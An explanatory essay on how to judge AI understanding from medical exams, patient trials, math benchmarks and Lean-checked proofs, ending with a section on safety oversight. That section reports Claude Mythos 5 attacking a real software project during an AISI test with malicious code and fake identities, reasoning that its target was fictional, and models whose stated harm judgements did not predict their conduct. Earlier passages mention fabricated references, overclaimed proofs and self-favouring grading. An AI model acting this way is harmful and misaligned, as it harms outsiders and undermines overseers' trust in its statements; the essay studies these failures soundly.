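Researchers can rarely trace how a large model reached a particular medical answer, so most of the evidence about medical understanding comes from exams, altered questions and trials with users. Exam scores are now very high. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the Japanese national medical examination, which about 90 percent of medical students pass. On 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2 percent, GPT-5 96.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1 percent and Grok-4 95.6 percent. GPT-4o scored 89.2 percent on the exam in an earlier study by the same group.

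Memorised answers cannot explain the models' scores on the 2025 exam, because Japan's health ministry published the questions and answers in April 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. The models did about as well on that exam as on the older one.

The models also tended to do worse on questions that students found harder. Claude correctly answered 98.2 percent of the questions that at least 90 percent of students got right, but 87.2 percent of those that fewer than 70 percent got right. The older ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested on school mathematics showed no such pattern.

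The Japanese study concludes that the models' mistakes were concentrated in clinical questions, which describe a case, and that they were nearly perfect on general questions about medical facts. This conclusion seems to come from an arithmetic error. The paper's percentages are based on totals of 293 general and 497 clinical questions, but its own counts are 300 and 493. With the right totals, GPT-5 answered 96.7 percent of the general questions and 96.1 percent of the clinical ones correctly, and Claude and Gemini did slightly better on the clinical ones.

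Scores vary by field. GPT-5 got 96.5 percent in *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*. In *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, it got 91 percent on questions for physical therapists, 83 percent for speech-language pathologists and 79 percent for occupational therapists.

A high medical exam score does not establish whether a model reasons about the case it is given, or whether its correct answers predict useful advice to patients. A model could reason well about a case and still advise the patient badly, or the reverse.

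### Taking away the right option

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, so a model might choose the option that usually goes with the words in the question, without working out what the patient needs. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on MedQA, a standard benchmark of medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option in 100 questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the results, and the researchers kept the 68 questions for which the new option was correct. They argued that a model that reasoned about the case should do as well on the changed questions as on the originals, because the medical facts were the same.

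All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, a drop of 8.8 percentage points, and o3-mini went from 65 to 54, a drop of 16.2 points. Llama-3.3-70B went from 55 to 29, a drop of 38.2 points. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points, but the paper's text and table differ on how much each one lost. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, held up best, as reasoning models also did on the altered false-belief stories.

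The change makes the questions harder even for someone who knows the medicine. Instead of only seeing that one option is better than the others, a candidate now has to be sure that every other option is wrong, and a second-best treatment can be hard to rule out. After the clinician's review, 32 of the 100 altered questions were left out of the test, which may reflect this problem.

Nobody gave the altered questions to doctors, who might also have lost several points, so DeepSeek-R1's drop could be ordinary. The size of the drop is also uncertain because there were only 68 questions, and the paper's margin of error runs from about 3 to 19 points. Llama's result is harder to discount, because Llama chose an option on more than half the questions that a clinician had judged wrong.

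*From Small to Large* (2026) comes closest to a retest on current models. It gave twelve of them questions from four medical benchmarks, with and without the answer choices. The strongest models beat the human-expert baseline on two of the benchmarks when given the choices. Scores fell without the choices, and they fell more for small models that a hospital could run on its own computers than for frontier models. The paper concludes that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the choices.

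Doctors also find it easier to recognise an answer than to come up with one, so a model's lower score without answer choices doesn't show that it lacks medical knowledge. But patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses, so that lower score is the better guide to how the model will do with a patient.

The same study looked for memorised questions by showing the models only the choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this about 25 percent of the time. They may have seen some of those questions in training, or they may have guessed from the choices. But each model's accuracy on the questions it could not reconstruct was close to its overall score, so memorising explains little of its success.

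A model can also find clues in the wrong options. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5 on medical questions with images. Without the images, GPT-5 still got 37.7 percent right, while guessing among five options would give 20 percent. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, and the score fell to 20 percent. The original options had evidently helped GPT-5 answer questions about images it could not see, much as recognising the hospital helped the pneumonia detector.

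When GPT-5 could see the images, replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones raised its score from 66.3 to 90.9 percent. The study presents this as further evidence that the model relies on shallow elimination. That inference is weak, because a competent doctor would also score higher if the wrong options were irrelevant.

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* examined the explanations GPT-5 gave for its answers on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam. GPT-5 beat the average score of senior trainees, and its reasoning was usually good when its answer was right. However, it made up or misrepresented a third of its references, for right answers as well as wrong ones. Even a medically sound explanation does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1.

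*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a case in which GPT-5's answer did not follow from its own explanation. Asked whether a type of shoulder surgery helps people with muscular dystrophy, the model wrote that there were no randomised trials and all the data were observational, but then answered "yes" instead of "no evidence". It also sometimes treated the words "no significant" as a sign of a negative result when the numbers were positive.

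### Questions that punish habit

Another way to find out whether a model reasons about a case is to write a case in which the usual answer is wrong. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wanted to provoke the *Einstellung* effect, in which people stick to a familiar method even though it does not suit the problem.

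One question involves a patient on blood-thinning drugs, which medical texts often link to bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain to bleed. In another, someone has measured blood pressure in an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1's answer was to measure it again, on the grounds that special cuffs can take a reading from the forehead, but no such cuffs exist. About half the questions also offered the option of seeking more information, which is sometimes the right thing to do before treating a patient.

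The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52 percent right, and o1 got 48 percent. Five physicians averaged 66 percent. The researchers also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by no more than ten days, and the best models repeated their answers, including wrong ones, more consistently than their accuracy justified. A user who repeats a question and gets the same reply therefore has less reason to trust it than it might seem.

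On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong. They averaged 36 percent on those questions and 73 percent on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51 percent on the same 20, which implies about 52 percent on the other 80, so the questions most physicians got wrong were about as hard for the model as the others. Twenty questions are too few to measure this precisely, but this is what we would expect if LLMs do not share human misunderstandings, as Mancoridis and colleagues feared.

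The test showed that models with high scores on ordinary medical exams could miss a decisive fact when the rest of the case looked familiar. The score of 52 percent does not estimate how often these models would be wrong in a clinic, because Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to exploit a suspected weakness, and they acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

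### What happened when people asked the models

A model that reasoned perfectly about written cases might still fail to help someone who is ill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

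Three groups had to use an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of these conditions.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group, who did not use an LLM, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who did. Both groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and overall they chose correctly 43 percent of the time.

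The conversations show how much was lost at each stage:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from what people told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little basis for suggesting anything else.

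The second loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One person explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident", the kind of cue that misled people in the experiments on trust.

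The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

The models could name a relevant condition almost every time someone gave them all the facts, so the trial does not show that they lacked medical understanding. An exam question also gives a candidate the relevant facts, because its author has already decided which ones to include. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors learn to ask. A written exam doesn't test that skill or the ability to make sure a patient understands the advice, so the high exam scores are compatible with the poor results in the trial.

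The gap between 94.9 and 34.5 percent probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as right if it named any one relevant condition, so a longer list had a better chance. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked directly may have listed more. The choice of what to do avoids this problem because everyone had to pick one of five options. On that choice, the models alone were right 56.3 percent of the time and the people using them at most 44.2 percent. The headline figure doesn't show that, even with all the facts, the models chose the wrong course of action almost half the time.

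The participants were also acting out a scenario for £2.25. Someone with a real headache would have more to say about it and more reason to read the reply carefully. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models was a reasoning model. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people who use them will benefit.

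Benchmark scores would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions matching a scenario, but fewer than 20 percent of the people using it gave the right answer for that scenario.

The researchers also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient, a much cheaper way to test a medical chatbot. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. For each model, the simulated patients and real people did well in different scenarios.

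### An AI that asks its own questions

If patients don't know what to mention, a system that prompts them with the right questions could recover some of what they leave out. Most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that gathers this information step by step.

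The test works like a long consultation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes the format. Each case starts with a short summary. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The AI or the doctor must decide which questions to ask and which medical tests to order.

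MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

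The physicians' scores without references resemble those in the early version. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians in that version had to work without the textbooks and colleagues that doctors normally use. The new results show they were partly right, since references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, but a gap of 47 points remained. The physicians still worked alone, and the study did not include the specialist teams that a hospital could call on for such cases. The emergency cases make a fairer comparison because they are closer to what most doctors see.

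*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes the system as a single language model playing five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests per round. The third looks for evidence against the others' current conclusions. The fourth tracks the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

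The report also describes a case from the study. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit. It proposed scurvy as the cause and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

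GPT-5 would presumably have recognised scurvy in an exam question that put the diet, the operation and the gums together. Working alone, it pursued its first idea, and the researchers saw this in some other cases too. The dissenting doctor's role is to prevent this. One illustrative case can't show how much each role contributed, but it suggests that the same knowledge can lead to very different results depending on how a system uses it. Someone who judged LLMs only by GPT-5's attempt would have underestimated what a better-organised system could do.

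The study changes the answer to the question of whether such systems can reason about a case. The AI starts with little of the case and has no options to choose from, so a shortcut that links the wording of a complete case description to a diagnosis would be much less useful. It has to work out which missing fact would distinguish one disease from another. Success at this is better evidence of medical understanding than an exam score. A model might have seen some of the journal cases in training, since they had already been published, but it would still have had to recognise them from a brief summary and the findings it asked for.

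Microsoft's result is weaker evidence about whether the public will get useful advice. The gatekeeper reads from a complete file and answers in medical language, while a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. Bean and colleagues found that results with simulated patients poorly predicted results with real ones. Microsoft's test also didn't require anyone to understand the diagnosis or decide whether to act on it, and at that stage people in the trial lost about half of the relevant conditions the models had named. The result also doesn't apply to someone typing symptoms into an ordinary chatbot that does not question them in this way.

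Another study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). M3 Global Research reports that the cases included the charts of 76 people treated at a Boston emergency department, and that across its tasks the model included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80 percent of the time. Real charts are messier than exam questions, but hospital staff had already examined these patients and recorded their findings. The results therefore better support using such a model to give doctors a second opinion than using it to replace a first consultation.

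Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. This should show whether the system can get the facts it needs from patients. Researchers would also have to record what the patients understood and did next to find out whether its advice helps them.

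## Mathematical answers, written proofs and computer-checked proofs

Mathematical answers are easier to check than medical advice because a trained reader can go through the argument, and a computer can now check many such arguments too. The evidence about AI has also changed very quickly in this field. In 2024, an irrelevant remark in a school problem could mislead leading models. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

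### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that Bean and colleagues examined, scores only the final number. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its problems into templates, varied the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. The new numbers were about as large as the old ones, so a model that followed the reasoning should have scored about the same. The researchers also wrote harder versions with two extra conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with a remark irrelevant to the answer.

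| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the problem mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. o1-preview subtracted the 10 percent and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

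Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and the researchers acknowledge that the drops in score are not statistically significant under a test that critics of the study prefer.

The irrelevant remarks are better evidence of a shortcut. GSM8K problems normally include only what a solver needs, so a habit of using every number does no harm there. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same problem with the remark removed helped some of them but left others as easily misled as before. However, no pupils took the test for comparison, and some pupils might also have subtracted the small kiwis.

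### Olympiad problems that require a proof

A right final answer can come from spotting a pattern. One problem in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for every positive whole number k for which

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number whatever positive whole number n is. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 these numbers are 1, 2 and 1, so the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3. Putting in k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6, which suggests that the answer is all even numbers.

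That answer is correct and would get full credit in a contest that marked only final answers. But this calculation covers a single value of n, and a proof has to cover all of them. Someone who has only noticed the pattern can give the answer without being able to prove it, so a proof is much better evidence that its author knows why the answer is right.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on all six problems from this olympiad. Some of them had rivalled top human competitors in contests that mark only final answers. Each model tried every problem four times. Two judges with olympiad experience graded each proof out of seven points, for a maximum total of 42.

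The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0, while the other seven got 2.0 or less. On the problem about k, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers fit but then gave just 2 as its final answer, so a wrong final answer can also follow correct work. Petrov and colleagues blame QwQ's mistake on training that rewards a single final answer.

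The judges often saw models assume that a pattern in small cases would continue, which is a good way to find a numerical answer but does not prove it. o3-mini frequently skipped essential steps, calling them "trivial". Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so their confidence did not help distinguish good proofs from bad ones.

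These scores were outdated within months. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires written proofs, and reached the gold-medal standard. Anyone who had treated the earlier scores as a lasting limit would have badly underestimated later systems.

### How Lean checks a proof

Human judges can grade six olympiad problems, but they cannot keep up with AI systems that produce proofs thousands of pages long. Lean, a programming language dating from 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026), lets a computer check proofs. The author first writes the theorem's statement as code, then writes a proof, also as code, that derives the statement from basic axioms and results already proved in Lean. Many of those results are in a shared library called Mathlib.

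A small program called the kernel then checks the proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic. A human reader might accept a step because the author calls it trivial, but the kernel accepts only steps that the code supplies. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Users have to trust the kernel, but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

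Mathematicians valued computer-checked proofs before AI wrote many proofs, because no one can check every result they use. Leonardo de Moura, who created the language Lean, told the Simons Foundation that it lets people work with others they have never met.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. If true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

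On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The next day, the people who maintain and use Lean certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

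1. **The statement is right.** Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement more than a year before the proof. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same file as a result.
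3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent programs compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers written in different programming languages.

The extra checkers mattered because AI had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel. A bug could make the kernel accept a false proof, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Still, he helped build a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept false proofs if standard set theory is consistent.

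*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its reliability under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel had checked that reliability proof, and checkers written by other people also accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so using one piece of Claude's work to check another was less circular than it may sound.

### Relying on a proof without judging its author

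None of these checks required anyone to decide whether Claude understands number theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one in a hundred of a system's proofs is valid, and that the checks accept every valid proof and one in a million invalid ones. The probability that an accepted proof is valid is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.9999.

The system's terrible record hardly matters, because the checker is so unlikely to accept an invalid proof. It would matter if the system kept submitting invalid proofs of a false statement until the checker accepted one, so even obscure bugs in the checker's kernel are worth fixing.

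Torres reports that on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proof, a 940-page draft proof of a generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Even someone who knows a subject well can make a mistake in 940 pages, so readers need to check a proof whoever wrote it.

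A certificate covers only the theorem it certifies, so it does not make Claude's next unchecked argument reliable, though someone can run that argument through Lean too. It also does not show what Claude would have achieved alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It would be a mistake to expect the same result whenever someone asks Claude to solve a famous problem.

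### Does the code state the right theorem?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. In his code, he states that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

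Lean would at least reject any proof of that statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author required all three numbers to be positive but also accidentally required c to be smaller than a, the statement would be true for an obvious reason. Lean would accept a short proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of Fermat's theorem.

An expert can spot such errors in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was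 right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable, since leaving out one of the groups would probably make the statement false, but a successful proof is weaker evidence than the expert review of the Riemann hypothesis statement.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows why readers should find out exactly what the computer checked. About 45 percent came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts without it because of a sign error, which a Lean check would catch if it affected the proof. The error rate cannot be estimated from these three withdrawals, because readers need time to go through hundreds of papers.

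Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but in many cases nobody had yet run them.

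A written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem can also differ. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result, about the equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct, much as Claude's correct sum did not show that its account of carrying the 1 was accurate.

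Some mathematicians now use AI to translate their own papers into Lean, as *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) recommends. A successful check confirms the result, but they still have to compare the Lean proof with the written one before trusting every step in the paper.

### Whether a proof shows understanding

A long and difficult proof by a human has been excellent evidence of understanding. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain in *After Math* that no mathematician could have produced an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. They argue that AI can separate *logical* proof, which a machine can verify, from *intelligible* proof, which lets people see why the theorem is true and use its ideas elsewhere, although the two used to go together. Writing after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, they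 called the result an answer but not yet a solution.

Other mathematicians share the concern. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes proofs as a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and wants universities to reward good explanations as well as proofs. Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) later ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them and placed Alpöge's last.

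These arguments mainly concern what people learn from a proof, and they don't settle whether the system that found it understood anything. A proof that nobody can yet read might still contain excellent ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to explain the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. Tao noted that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in two deep areas of number theory. He expected people to need some time to digest it, though they can at least ask Alpöge for help.

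The case for crediting Claude with some understanding is that there was no existing proof to memorise, and a chain of loose associations would almost certainly break somewhere in 17 million lines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point in the joking title of his post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. I find this persuasive against the strong parrot view, which the experiments with invented languages had already weakened.

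A computer-checked proof is less persuasive as evidence of understanding if that means reliably solving a whole range of problems. Lean would accept a valid proof whether it took thousands of failed attempts or came from a clear grasp of the subject. Valid proofs can also lack the insight that people expect. In Petrov and colleagues' study, nine attempts at the geometry problem were correct, but all of them relied on lengthy algebra instead of the geometric ideas that would have made the problem simpler. A better test of Claude's understanding would be to change the assumptions of a theorem it had proved and ask it which steps still work.

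### Work that has no such checker

Some software can get the same kind of guarantee as a theorem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and then proved the new code correct for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests can try only some. But someone still has to define "correct" precisely, which is much easier for file compression than for an app that people will enjoy using.

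Most of the work people want from AI doesn't involve a precise statement that could be proved. No proof checker can confirm that a patient should go to hospital, that a photograph shows a horse, or that a business plan will succeed. Scientists can test a prediction by experiment, but this may take years and rarely covers every case. Even within mathematics, no program can certify that a question is worth asking or that an explanation is helpful.

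Another option is to have a language model check the work. Petrov and colleagues tried this with the olympiad proofs, giving the grading models a correct solution and the marking scheme. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, whereas the human judges had given them 0.9. o4-mini's grades were closer to the judges' but favoured models made by OpenAI, its own developer. Current models are probably much better graders. But unlike a verdict from Lean's kernel, a model's verdict depends on how well the model understands the subject, so anyone who relies on it first has to find out how well it grades.

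## Overestimating and underestimating models in safety oversight

People who oversee AI systems have to predict a model's actions as well as its answers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. During one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

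This was the worst case, but there were others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told them to stay off the internet. The Record quotes the institute as saying its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the conduct. The incident therefore doesn't show how often a released model with its safeguards on would do such things. It is better evidence about the model's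 own judgement, which an overseer has to rely on when safeguards fail.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In its written reasoning during the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the testers had invented them. AISI's technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether this mistake explained the attack.

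On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as fictional. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With each version of the summary, they had Mythos 5 continue the task in some runs, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. In other runs, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

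With about four facts added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 added, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, though the researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing.

Six other models continued from the same summary. Five of them (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) frequently carried on with the attack, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When asked, all six consistently said that attacking would cause harm, so an overseer who had only their answers could not have identified the one that would refrain. As in the earlier probability example, a right answer is hardly any evidence of restraint if models that attack give it as often as models that don't.

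A direct order had much more effect than information about harm. When the researchers added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. An order also covers only the harms somebody anticipated, and people want a model to use good judgement about the rest.

GPT-4o could define an ABAB rhyme scheme but fail to complete one. Predicting that a model will behave well from its correct statements about right and wrong is riskier, because the model has to apply the principle to its own situation and act on it when that means giving up on the task.

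### Did the model think its target was fictional?

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed that the maintainer was fictional, it was mistaken about the facts rather than indifferent to harm. Some of the evidence fits this. When the researchers questioned the model after each step of the 25 runs with all 16 additions, it said more and more often that the maintainer was fictional. This change in its answers may explain part of the gap between its words and its conduct. The model could also have noticed something real, since a program was inventing the maintainer's side in these follow-up experiments.

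Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence the model had did not support the change. They also built a larger evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 attempted the full attack 60 percent of the time. In fewer than 10 percent of samples, it wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so at least five in six attacks came without such a statement. It wrote more often that online services such as the code-sharing site were real than that they were simulated, although it often wrote both in the same run.

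Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was fictional. It argued that no responsible exercise would depend on attacking a stranger, so this person must belong to the exercise. That assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

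The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was fictional. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached conclusions that would let it finish the task acceptably. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the maintainer was real and readers are less likely to notice weak arguments for a true conclusion.

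Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names motivated reasoning as a cause, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI suspects that rewarding finished tasks in training encourages both bad reasoning and acting on it. Its researchers had no access to the training details and describe their evidence for this as indirect.

A simpler possibility is that the models often did not consider harm while they worked, and that asking whether an attack would hurt someone made them consider it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with a continued attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and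 Opus 5. The question about harm may have prompted the other models to answer more cautiously than they otherwise would have.

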